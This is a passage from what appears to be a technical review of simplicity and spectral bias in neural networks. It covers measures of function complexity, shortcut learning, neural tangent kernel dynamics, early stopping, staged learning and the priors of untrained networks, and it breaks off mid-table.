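| Always 0 | 0000000000000000 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy of the last bit | 0101010101010101 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Coin tosses | 0010111000110100 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Parity | 0110100110010110 | 7 | 1 |

A very short program can compute parity by adding up the bits and reporting whether the total is odd, and it hardly gets longer as the number of bits grows. Yet the compressor cuts parity's table into more pieces than it does the coin tosses. With longer strings, parity's table compresses better because large blocks of it recur. But a compressor of this kind detects only repetition and can overlook other regularities.

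*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the Lempel-Ziv measure correlates well with other measures of simplicity, such as the number of operations in the shortest Boolean expression for a function. It uses this to answer the worry that networks seem biased towards simplicity only because of the measure chosen. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study, argues that even a good match with description length would not make networks universal learners, because they still depend on restrictive inductive biases.

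A cruder measure is entropy, which is low when nearly all the outputs in a function's truth table are the same. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that perceptrons with random weights favour such functions, and that this bias alone makes simple functions more likely. But a simple function can also have high entropy. The function that copies the last bit of its input is simple, yet it has the highest possible entropy because its truth table has equal numbers of zeros and ones.

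Finally, one can call a function simple if a learner needs few examples to get it right on every input. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* derives a complexity score from this idea, which its author checked on all 65,536 functions of four bits. The score correlated strongly with how long networks took to learn a function and how well they generalized.

### Parity and the faint pixel

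These measures disagree about whether parity is simple, and they disagree in a different way about a rule that reads one faint pixel. Suppose someone alters the same pixel in every training picture, making it very slightly brighter than average for waterbirds and darker for landbirds. A rule that reads this pixel classifies every training picture correctly.

| Measure | Parity of $n$ bits | Faint pixel |
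|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | $n$ cuts along one line | One cut |
| Frequency | Highest possible | High, unless one rescales the pixel |
| Shortest description | Short | Short |
| Sensitivity | 1, the maximum | 1 divided by the number of pixels |
| Directions used | One | One |
| Examples needed | About $n$, if the learner expects a parity | Few, if the learner expects one pixel to decide |

Parity depends only on the total number of ones in the input, so it uses a single direction. Its output changes at every step along that direction, which shows that a function can depend on a single direction in its input and still be extremely jagged. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have short descriptions, but functions with short descriptions don't always have low sensitivity. Parity is an example, because it has a short description but its output changes whenever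 any one bit is flipped.

The number of examples needed to learn a parity depends on the learner. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of 40 bits. There are about a trillion subsets, but each example rules out about half of those that remain, so a few more than 40 examples will usually identify the right one, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) says that the problem is not hard without noise, but proves that gradient descent from random initial weights cannot solve it in a reasonable time. In the paper's experiment, a network fitted the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient descent can succeed from specially chosen initial weights, so whether a function is easy for gradient descent also depends on where training starts.

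The type of network also matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave random weights to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence item by item, and to Transformers, the type behind most current language models. On strings of five bits, about one in 30,000 LSTMs computed parity, while none of 10 million Transformers did.

The faint pixel is simple by most of the measures, but gradient descent learns it slowly. Let the pixel be $+a$ for waterbirds and $-a$ for landbirds, and let the model multiply it by a weight $w$ to predict a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The error on every picture is $(1-wa)^2$. By the rule for gradient descent, each step multiplies the remaining gap, $1-wa$, by

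$$1 - 2\epsilon a^2$$

With a step size $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a pixel at full strength ($a = 1$), the gap halves in about three steps. With $a = 0.01$, it takes about 35,000 steps. If the model can use another feature to close most of the gap in the meantime, little error will be left to make the pixel's weight grow.

Frequency is the only measure in the table that reflects this difficulty, because it depends on the scale of the input. To follow the pixel rule, the output has to go from −1 to +1 while the pixel's value changes by only 0.02. Multiplying that value by 100 would turn the same rule into a gentle slope. The next section explains why networks learn slow variation first.

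Theorems about linearly separable features sometimes hold only at certain scales. Morwani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a wide network with one hidden layer relies only on the one linearly separable input, no matter how many other inputs could separate the classes with a curved boundary. But the theorem requires the separable input to stay at least 1 away from the boundary, on a scale where the others take values such as −1, 0 and 1. The faint pixel is a hundred times too weak to meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

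*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that linear models, too, can depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the label perfectly and linearly. This happens because gradient descent favours the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. A faint feature contributes little to the margin unless its weight is very large.

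The measures probably don't disagree often in practice. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility were closely correlated across networks with random weights, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found a significant correlation between sensitivity and several other measures. Paren also expects the measures to agree except on carefully constructed functions. However, the correlations come from functions that random networks produce, and these networks rarely or never produce parity. The correlations suggest that the choice of measure matters little for typical functions, but they are a poor reason to treat the measures as interchangeable in a proof or in an experiment with artificial data.

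### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe features by two properties instead of a single measure of simplicity. The first is predictivity, the probability that a feature agrees with the label. If the feature is a number $z_i$ whose sign indicates the class, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

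The background in the Waterbirds training set has a predictivity of 0.95, and the faint pixel has a predictivity of 1. Predictivity is close to the validity of a cue in research on heuristics, except that validity leaves out comparisons in which the cue doesn't discriminate.

Availability is how easily a model can extract a feature and use it. Hermann and colleagues give no single formula for it. They propose two factors that should affect it and build both into artificial data. One is amplification, a number $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the feature:

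$$e_i = \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a random direction in a space of 100 inputs. Amplification can stand for a feature's strength or for how often it is repeated, as when a background fills most of a picture. The other factor is nesting, in which the researchers pass the feature through several layers of a random network, so a model has to undo more steps to recover it. They then add the features together to form the input. Neither factor changes a feature's predictivity, because the underlying $z_i$ stays the same.

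Paren writes that Hermann and colleagues introduced availability to get around the lack of agreement on what "simple" means. They themselves explain it by the finding that networks sometimes prefer the less predictive of two features, which predictivity alone can't account for. An earlier concept, feature strength, didn't help because it mixed predictivity with availability. Paren's explanation is compatible with theirs. A faint pixel and a deeply nested feature are both hard for a network to use, and one can study both without deciding which is less simple.

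Paren's experiments use parities in the same way. Random errors in the labels lower a feature's predictivity, and a longer string of bits lowers its availability.

### The risk of a circular definition

If "simple" means only "what networks learn first", then the claim that networks learn simple functions first is true by definition and explains nothing. The same objection applies to availability. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and found that the networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. That inference is reasonable, but the background's availability can't then explain why the networks relied on it, because their reliance was the only evidence that it was more available.

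To avoid a circular explanation, researchers can measure simplicity or availability without looking at what the trained network does. Hermann and colleagues did this in their artificial data by setting the amplification before training. For Waterbirds, they changed the backgrounds in ways that should make them less available, such as removing their colour or shrinking the area they covered, and accuracy on the birds rose. Accuracy could have failed to rise, so the result is evidence about availability rather than a consequence of how it was defined.

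The number of linear pieces, the length of a compressed truth table and sensitivity also qualify, because one can compute them from the data or the function alone. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) used sensitivity to predict that Transformers would settle on a wrong function if it had lower sensitivity than the right one and fitted noisy data about as well. They then built tasks in which this happened.

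Some measures of simplicity are only partly independent of the network. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks usually favor whichever feature a linear model can more easily decode from the untrained network. Measuring before training avoids the circularity of defining simple features as the ones networks learn, but the result still depends on the network, so a feature could be simple for one architecture and complicated for another.

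With an independent measure of simplicity, the claim that networks are biased toward simple functions can be tested, and it is false for some networks. Teney and colleagues found that networks built from ReLUs, units that turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, almost always compute low-frequency functions when their weights are random. Networks built from sine or tanh units compute much more complex functions as their weights grow. The researchers also designed a network whose random functions look like white noise. Under the circular definition, all of these networks would count as biased toward simple functions, whatever they learned.

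## Spectral bias and why low frequencies are learned first

The wave $\sin(2\pi k z)$ rises and falls $k$ times as $z$ goes from 0 to 1, and $k is its frequency. At $k = 1$ the wave changes slowly, so nearby inputs get nearly the same output. At $k = 50$ it goes from peak to trough within a hundredth of the range. When a function is made up of several waves, each has its own height, or amplitude, and spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns those amplitudes.

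### The sine-wave experiments

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network had six layers of 256 ReLUs. Each of the 80,000 training steps used the same 200 evenly spaced points from the target, so random batches could not affect the order of learning. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured how much of each wave was present in the output. The network fitted the waves in order of frequency, from lowest to highest.

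In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. A wave's contribution to the squared error grows with the square of its amplitude, so the fastest wave accounted for 100 times as much error as the slowest. The network still fitted the slow waves first. Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the error most per unit of change in the weights, and a small change in the weights evidently alters the slow part of the output much more than the fast part.

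Rahaman and colleagues also tested how sensitive the learned waves were to changes in the network's weights. They trained a network on frequencies from 10 to 50, added a random change of fixed size to its weights, and averaged the result over 100 such changes. The high-frequency waves shrank much more than the low-frequency ones. The researchers infer that a network can produce high frequencies only if many weights are finely tuned together, and that few possible weight settings achieve this.

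*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same ordering, which Xu's group had found independently in 2018. It compares a neural network with the Jacobi method, a classical way of solving equations by repeated correction, on an equation from physics. The network removed low-frequency errors first and the Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first, so learning low frequencies first is not a general property of iterative methods.

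Pictures have too many pixels for anyone to measure frequencies directly, so Xu and colleagues replaced each picture's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar pictures. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the target and its difference from the true label as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs the same way. The error in the low-frequency part fell much faster on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and also with VGG16, a large image-recognition network.

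### The neural tangent kernel

One can derive this ordering from the rule for gradient descent. Let the loss $E$ be half the sum of the squared errors. One small step of size $\epsilon$ then changes the output at any input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_{i} K(x, x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, so that correcting the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$.

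Suppose there are only two training inputs, and $K$ is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. If both outputs are too low by 1, correcting each one also raises the other, and both rise by $1.8\epsilon$. If one output is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, the corrections partly cancel, and each output moves only $0.2\epsilon$ in the right direction. The error that the two inputs share therefore shrinks nine times as fast as the difference between their errors.

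The same thing happens with many inputs. When an error varies slowly, neighbouring inputs have similar errors, so their corrections add up. When it varies rapidly, neighbouring errors have opposite signs, so the corrections mostly cancel.

To make this exact, one looks for patterns of error that the kernel only rescales. These are its eigenfunctions, and the factor by which it rescales pattern $k$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. In the example, the patterns are "both equally wrong" and "wrong in opposite directions", with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. Each step multiplies the error along pattern $k$ by $1-\epsilon\lambda_k$, so after $t$ small steps

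$$e_k(t) \approx e_k(0)\, e^{-\epsilon \lambda_k t}$$

The faint pixel in the previous section followed the same rule, with a single eigenvalue proportional to $a^2$. The fraction of the error that remains does not depend on the initial error $e_k(0)$, which fits the finding that the network still learned the slow waves first when the fast ones had larger amplitudes. The formula assumes that $K$ stays constant during training, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinite width.

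If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. How fast their eigenvalues fall depends on the network. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews a formula for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a single input, the formula contains terms that fall as $1/k^2$ and $1/k^4$, and the $1/k^2$ term dominates at high frequencies. The table assumes $\lambda_k = \lambda_1/k^2$.

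| Frequency $k$ | Error left when 1% remains at $k=1$ | Error left after ten times as long | Time to reach 1%, relative to $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.001% | 4 |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 25 |
| 10 | 95% | 63% | 100 |

When the network has almost finished learning the lowest-frequency wave, it has hardly begun to learn the one with ten times that frequency.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* by measuring how long real networks took to fit waves of different frequencies to within 5%. In four sets of runs, the time grew roughly as $k^{1.94}$ to $k^{2.15}$, close to the predicted $k^2$. Two of the networks had five and ten hidden layers, so the prediction also held beyond the shallow networks for which the theory is simplest.

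For tanh units, the bias depends on the size of the weights. Xu, Zhang and Cai show that a unit with input weight $w$ contributes to the gradient at frequency $k$ roughly in proportion to $e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}$. This factor is more than 500 times as large at $k = 1$ as at $k = 5$ when $w = 1$, but less than 10 times as large when $w = 5$. This is consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that tanh networks compute more complex functions when their weights are larger.

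The order of learning follows the eigenvalues, which do not always fall as frequency rises. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) analyses a model whose eigenvalues are guaranteed to fall only above a certain frequency, and gives an example in which the wave with $k = 5$ converges before the wave with $k = 1$. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks favour the main directions of variation in their input data, and that these happen to be low frequencies in the usual examples. When the inputs were waves with frequencies centred on another value, the network learned frequencies near that value first.

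### Early stopping and ridge regression

If training stops before the network has fitted everything, it leaves out mainly the patterns with small eigenvalues. This resembles ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Write $\tau = \epsilon t$ for the total training time. Starting from zero, gradient descent has by then fitted a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Ridge regression with a penalty of strength $\theta$ fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\theta)$. Setting $\theta = 1/\tau$ makes the two comparable:

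| Method | Fitted share of a strong pattern ($\lambda = 1$) | Fitted share of a weak pattern ($\lambda = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $\tau = 10$ | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Ridge regression, $\theta = 0.1$ | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Gradient descent, $\tau = 100$ | practically 100% | 63.2% |
| Ridge regression, $\theta = 0.01$ | 99.0% | 50.0% |

Both methods fit the strong pattern more fully than the weak one, but gradient descent fits a larger share of each. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) note in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no choice of $\theta$ makes the two methods agree for every eigenvalue. But they prove that with $\theta = 1/\tau$, the expected squared error in the weights under gradient descent is never more than 1.69 times that under ridge regression. If the errors are averaged over true weights that favour no direction, the ratio with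 the best stopping time and the best penalty lies between 1 and 1.22.

Stopping early can improve prediction because weak patterns are hard to estimate from noisy data. In linear regression with noise of variance 1, fitting a direction completely gives its weight a variance of $1/\lambda$, which is 100 for the weak direction in the table. The formula of Ali and colleagues shows that stopping at $\tau = 10$ reduces this variance to 0.9 but leaves a squared bias of 0.82 times the square of the true weight. Early stopping therefore gives a lower total error unless the true weight is larger than about 11. More data raises the eigenvalue and lowers the variance, which reduces the benefit of stopping early.

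Sampling error is another reason to expect a benefit when the target is smooth. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, consider estimating a probability distribution over bit strings from a sample. Sampling error affects high and low frequencies about equally in absolute terms, but the true high-frequency part of a smooth distribution is close to zero. Most of the high-frequency variation in the sample is therefore error, and suppressing it improves the estimate.

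Rahaman and colleagues tested spectral bias by adding waves to the labels of MNIST pictures from two classes. When the added wave had a high frequency, the error on held-out pictures fell early in training and rose later, as the network began to fit the wave. Making this wave larger hardly affected the lowest error reached. A low-frequency wave did more harm because the network fitted it readily along with the true labels. Spectral bias thus protected the network only from noise that varied faster than the true pattern.

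### The frequency of a function and the frequency of an image

For an image classifier, spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how rapidly the classifier's output changes as the picture changes. Xu and colleagues warn against confusing this with image frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A plain grey picture has only the lowest image frequency, while a sharp edge or a fine texture contains high ones.

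A classifier can depend on high image frequencies and still have a low function frequency, or the reverse. For example, a rule could lay a chessboard pattern over a picture's pixels, add up the brightness of the pixels on white squares, and subtract the brightness of those on black squares. This rule responds only to very fine texture, but its output is a linear function of the pixels, which is about as smooth as a function can be. Another rule could use only the picture's average brightness but switch its answer every time the average rose by 1%. It would depend on the lowest image frequency but have a high function frequency.

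In natural photographs the two are connected, because high image frequencies tend to be weak. A rule based on fine texture therefore often has to respond strongly to a small difference, like the rule for the faint pixel. This favors learning coarse features first, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports shortcuts based on coarse features in tasks where texture matters. But the connection depends on high frequencies being weak in the photographs, and does not follow from spectral bias alone.

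### Measurements on photographs

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the frequency of the functions that modern image classifiers learn. In one experiment, they made the CIFAR-10 training labels less certain by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of images, then checked when the network began to reproduce the wave on new images. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost at once, but did not learn waves of sufficiently high frequency within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, so the bias was weaker in larger models.

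Their other method needs no change to the labels. They blended one picture gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded how unevenly the network's output changed along the way. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the output became smoother between pictures of the same class and more abrupt between pictures of different classes.

The same divergence appeared whenever accuracy improved, whether through a better architecture, more data, suitable alterations of the training images, or training a second network on the outputs of the first. More accurate networks were therefore smoother where the answer should stay the same and sharper where it should change. A single average frequency would hide this difference.

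On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap between the two kinds of path again grew during training. Within a class, the output sometimes became smoother in ResNets, but in CoAtNets, another family of networks, it became less smooth, though more slowly than between classes. ResNet50 also had higher frequencies within classes whose pictures varied more. The method is limited because a blend of two photographs is not a natural photograph, so the measurements partly describe how networks respond to pictures they would not normally be given.

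Later measurements have often concerned image frequency. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) scores a classifier by the share of its sensitivity that falls on an image's low frequencies, and treats a high share as a preference for simple solutions. The chessboard rule is a smooth function but would get a very low score, so such scores are only indirect evidence about spectral bias.

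The distinction matters less for networks that generate pictures, because the picture is their output. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) reports that an image generator trained with a particular loss produced low and middle frequencies about 20% too strongly. By the end of training, the low frequencies were correct, but some of the high ones were still missing. In a toy version with only two frequencies, the higher one never appeared.

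### Activation functions and input encodings

The activation function is the rule that each unit applies to its input, such as ReLU or tanh. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) predicted that spectral bias would disappear with the Hat function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else. A ReLU unit affects the output for all inputs beyond its starting point, so neighbouring units overlap almost completely. Hat units, if narrow enough, overlap only with near neighbours.

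They proved the consequence for a simplified network with $n$ units, in which only the output weights change. With ReLUs, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$, so doubling the number of units makes the ratio about 16 times as large. With suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows, and all patterns converge at roughly similar speeds.

They then trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on $\sin(x)+\sin(3x)+\sin(5x)$. The tanh and ReLU networks learned $\sin(x)$, the lowest frequency, first, but the Hat network showed no such order. The Hat network also started from larger random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.1, so this experiment alone does not show that the activation function caused the difference, though the theorem makes that more likely.

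The activation function seems to matter less in time-series forecasting. *FreIE* (2025) reports a similar bias there, even in linear models, which have no activation function. Changing the activation function did not give good results for this task.

Changing how the input is represented can also weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues bent the line of inputs into a flower-shaped curve in the plane and gave the network the two coordinates of each point. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies along the curve. The coordinates already oscillated along the curve, so a slowly varying function of them could vary rapidly along it.

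Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, use this idea deliberately. They replace an input $v$ with a list of waves,

$$\big(\cos(2\pi b_1 v),\ \sin(2\pi b_1 v),\ \ldots,\ \cos(2\pi b_m v),\ \sin(2\pi b_m v)\big)$$

If one of the frequencies $b_j$ is 50, a target that oscillates 50 times is already one of the network's inputs, and the network can copy it with a single weight. The encoding is useful in computer graphics, where a network may have to reproduce a detailed picture or scene from coordinates alone. The range of frequencies has to suit the task. *Using Gradient to Boost the Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that a wider range speeds up the learning of fine detail but too wide a range produces noisy images, and describes this as a choice between underfitting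 and overfitting.

Some physics problems have solutions that oscillate rapidly, and the bias toward low frequencies makes these solutions harder to learn. Xu, Zhang and Cai show that an ordinary network fails to solve a wave equation with a wave number of 205. A network that shifted the high frequencies down to low ones, learned those, and shifted them back gave an accurate solution. The bias is useful only when the target varies slowly with the inputs the network receives.

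### When the kernel changes

The formula for the shrinking error assumes a fixed kernel, and a network with a fixed kernel does not learn features. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a theory "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that the kernel of a ReLU network changes during training if the network is deep enough relative to its width.

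The change can make a network more accurate. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) cites a comparison by Arora and colleagues in which ordinary convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, performed 5 to 6% better than the fixed kernel of their infinitely wide counterparts. The size of the initial weights can also determine whether a network behaves like a fixed kernel or learns new features, according to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026).

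This weakens the explanation more than it weakens the observation. The experiments on sine waves and photographs used real networks of finite width and did not assume a fixed kernel. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) also gives theorems about the initial, intermediate and final stages of training that cover many layers, activation functions and losses. These theorems are too general to determine how strong the bias is in a particular network, as the Hat function shows.

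A changing kernel makes the late stages of training harder to predict. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) studies how the kernel aligns with the target function as features develop, and finds stronger alignment in deeper networks. A pattern that starts with a small eigenvalue could therefore acquire a larger one and become quick to learn. The eigenvalues of an untrained network may help predict what it learns first much more than what it has learned by the end.

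## Whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the network

There are three common explanations of why a trained network ends up with a simple function. Gradient descent may reach simple functions before complicated ones. The architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's units, may make most settings of the weights produce simple functions. Or, among the functions that fit the data, the simple ones may take up more of the space of possible weights than the complicated ones, so that almost any search would find a simple one.

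The kernel account attributes spectral bias to both architecture and gradient descent. The architecture determines the eigenvalues, which set the speeds of learning under gradient descent. To separate the two contributions, researchers have examined networks before training, trained them without gradients, and replaced the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

### Learning one component at a time

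A deep linear network has no activation function, so it computes a linear function however many layers it has. But its layers multiply one another, which makes it learn in stages.

The smallest example has one input $x$ with variance 1 and two weights, so the output is $vux$. Let $s$ be the average of $xy$ over the training data, which measures how strongly the input and the label $y$ go together. On half the mean squared error, gradient descent with very small steps changes $u$ at the rate $v(s-vu)$ and $v$ at the rate $u(s-vu)$. If the two weights start out equal, their product $p = vu$ follows

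$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s-p)$$

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so both weights change slowly while they are tiny. Their product grows exponentially from near zero at rate $2s$, rises steeply once it is no longer negligible, and levels off at $s$.

With many inputs and outputs, one can split the table of input-output averages into separate components, each with its own strength $s_k$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the standard proof that each component then follows its own copy of the equation. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny initial weights that line up with the components. Ignoring a logarithmic term for its starting size, the time needed to learn a component is proportional to $1/s_k$, so a component of strength 4 is learned four times as fast as one of strength 1.

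If both components start at a thousandth of their final size, the weaker one has reached only 1% when the stronger one reaches 90%. With a fixed kernel and eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the weaker one would have reached 44% by then. So a network that learns in stages can fit one component almost completely before it has noticeably begun to fit the next, and if training stops then, the weaker component is almost entirely missing.

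Between stages, the weights pass close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the error could still fall. The error hardly changes there, then drops as the next component grows. By the end of stage $r$, the learned function contains only the $r$ strongest components, so it is simple in the sense that it uses few directions.

Take-the-best also goes through cues one at a time, but in order of validity. A deep linear network's order depends on the average of $xy$, which is small both for a weak predictor and for a perfect predictor with small values, such as the faint pixel.

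### From components to units

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and networks with attention, the mechanism Transformers use to combine the items of a sequence. In this paper, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer.

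Their argument starts from symmetry. If two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical throughout training, so a network with 100 units in two identical groups behaves like a network with two units. If the gradient is zero at some point for a narrow network, a wider network has a matching point, which one can construct by copying a unit and dividing its output weight between the original and the copy. A wide network therefore contains the best solutions of narrower networks, usually as saddles. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues analyse, training from small weights moves from one of these saddles to another with a slightly larger number of effective units.

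The units grow at different times for reasons that depend on the architecture. In linear networks, the cause is that the components in the data have unequal strengths. In a simplified form of attention, the cause is that the heads start at unequal sizes, and their faster-than-exponential growth enlarges the relative differences between them. Under the simplest equation for such growth, $dv/dt = v^2$, a unit that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.038 when one that starts at 0.010 reaches 1.

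This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, because with more random starting sizes the largest ones lie closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. When they gave all the components in the data the same strength, the linear network learned them together after a single initial plateau, while the attention model still had several plateaus.

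The stages also depend on the initial weights. Large random weights generally remove them, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect them in most tanh networks either. Their analysis of the learning dynamics covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they offer a conjecture supported by simulations.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, prove that a two-layer network learns the relevant inputs in sequence for a class of targets. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the best direction for leaving the starting point when a deep ReLU network has small initial weights. In that direction, one component of the weights in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16.

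But networks do not always learn in stages. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. When the target contains several nonlinear features, the network starts learning them all at the same time, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. A classifier for two kinds of bird can have a single output, so it is unclear how far the idea that networks learn one component at a time applies to it.

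### Networks before training

Gradient descent has not changed an untrained network, so any preference for simple functions the network shows must come from its architecture and the distribution of its random weights. A single threshold unit with two binary inputs is a case that can be worked out by hand. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With suitable values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, it can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except parity and its opposite. Two of the 14 are constant, meaning they give the same output for every input. If all 14 were equally common, the unit would compute a constant function 14% of the time. When the three numbers are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, it does so about 55% of the time.

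Larger networks show the same unevenness. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that random networks with seven binary inputs mostly compute compressible functions. Some functions came up repeatedly in their samples, which almost certainly wouldn't happen in any realistic number of draws if all $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) were equally likely.

This preference varies with the architecture. Teney and colleagues showed this in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by comparing ReLU networks with sine and tanh networks. The networks were untrained, so the variation is hard to explain by gradient descent alone. Engineers have begun to choose components for their effect on this preference. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that combines normalisation, which keeps signals at a standard scale, with residual connections, which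 let a signal skip a layer. Both are supposed to make the network favour simple functions.

However, random networks almost never fit a real training set. Their bias toward simple functions is relevant to trained networks only if it still holds among networks that fit the data.

### The volume of simple solutions

One way to impose this requirement without gradients is to draw weights at random and discard every setting that gets a training example wrong. Let $P(f)$ be the share of random settings that compute the function $f$. Among the settings that remain, the share computing a function $f$ that fits the data is

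$$P(f \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\ \text{fits the data}} P(g)}$$

Suppose the threshold unit's only training example is that inputs 0, 0 should give 0. Seven of the 14 functions fit this example. Half of the random settings fit it too, and about 55% of those compute "always 0". Picking at random among the settings that fit is therefore most likely to give the simplest function, even without a search method biased toward it.

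Drawing random weights until the network fits the data is impractical for a large network, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated these shares with an approximation for very wide networks. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that the estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) found each function. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of the data.

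If volume explains the bias, training without gradients should work about as well. Lai and Jin (2025) report in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* that Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several gradient-free optimisers and reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. This is strong evidence that networks can predict well on new examples without gradient descent, but weaker evidence about simplicity, because two networks with the same accuracy can compute different functions.

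Lai and Jin also describe an experiment by Geiping and colleagues, who used the whole training set at every step instead of random batches. With explicit regularisation added, a ResNet-18 reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a well-tuned SGD run. The randomness in SGD is therefore not essential either. But the training still used gradient descent, so the experiment cannot distinguish the volume account from the stage-by-stage account.

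The volume explanation extends the architecture explanation more than it competes with it. Architecture and the distribution of weights determine $P(f)$, and the formula describes how $P(f)$ changes once the data rule out most functions. The next section discusses whether such a prior helps a network predict.

### Whether training preserves the initial bias

Gradient descent follows a path from its initial weights rather than drawing at random from the weights that fit the training data, so the result may depend on where it starts. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by multiplying the initial random weights of otherwise identical nine-layer ResNets by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and training them on CIFAR-10.

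With SGD at a low learning rate (the size of the training steps) and batches of 128, every network got more than 99.5% of the training pictures right, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. This gap barely changed when training ran for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, three more recent optimisers, the gap was only 4 to 5 percentage points.

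| Training method | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst starting scale |
|---|---|
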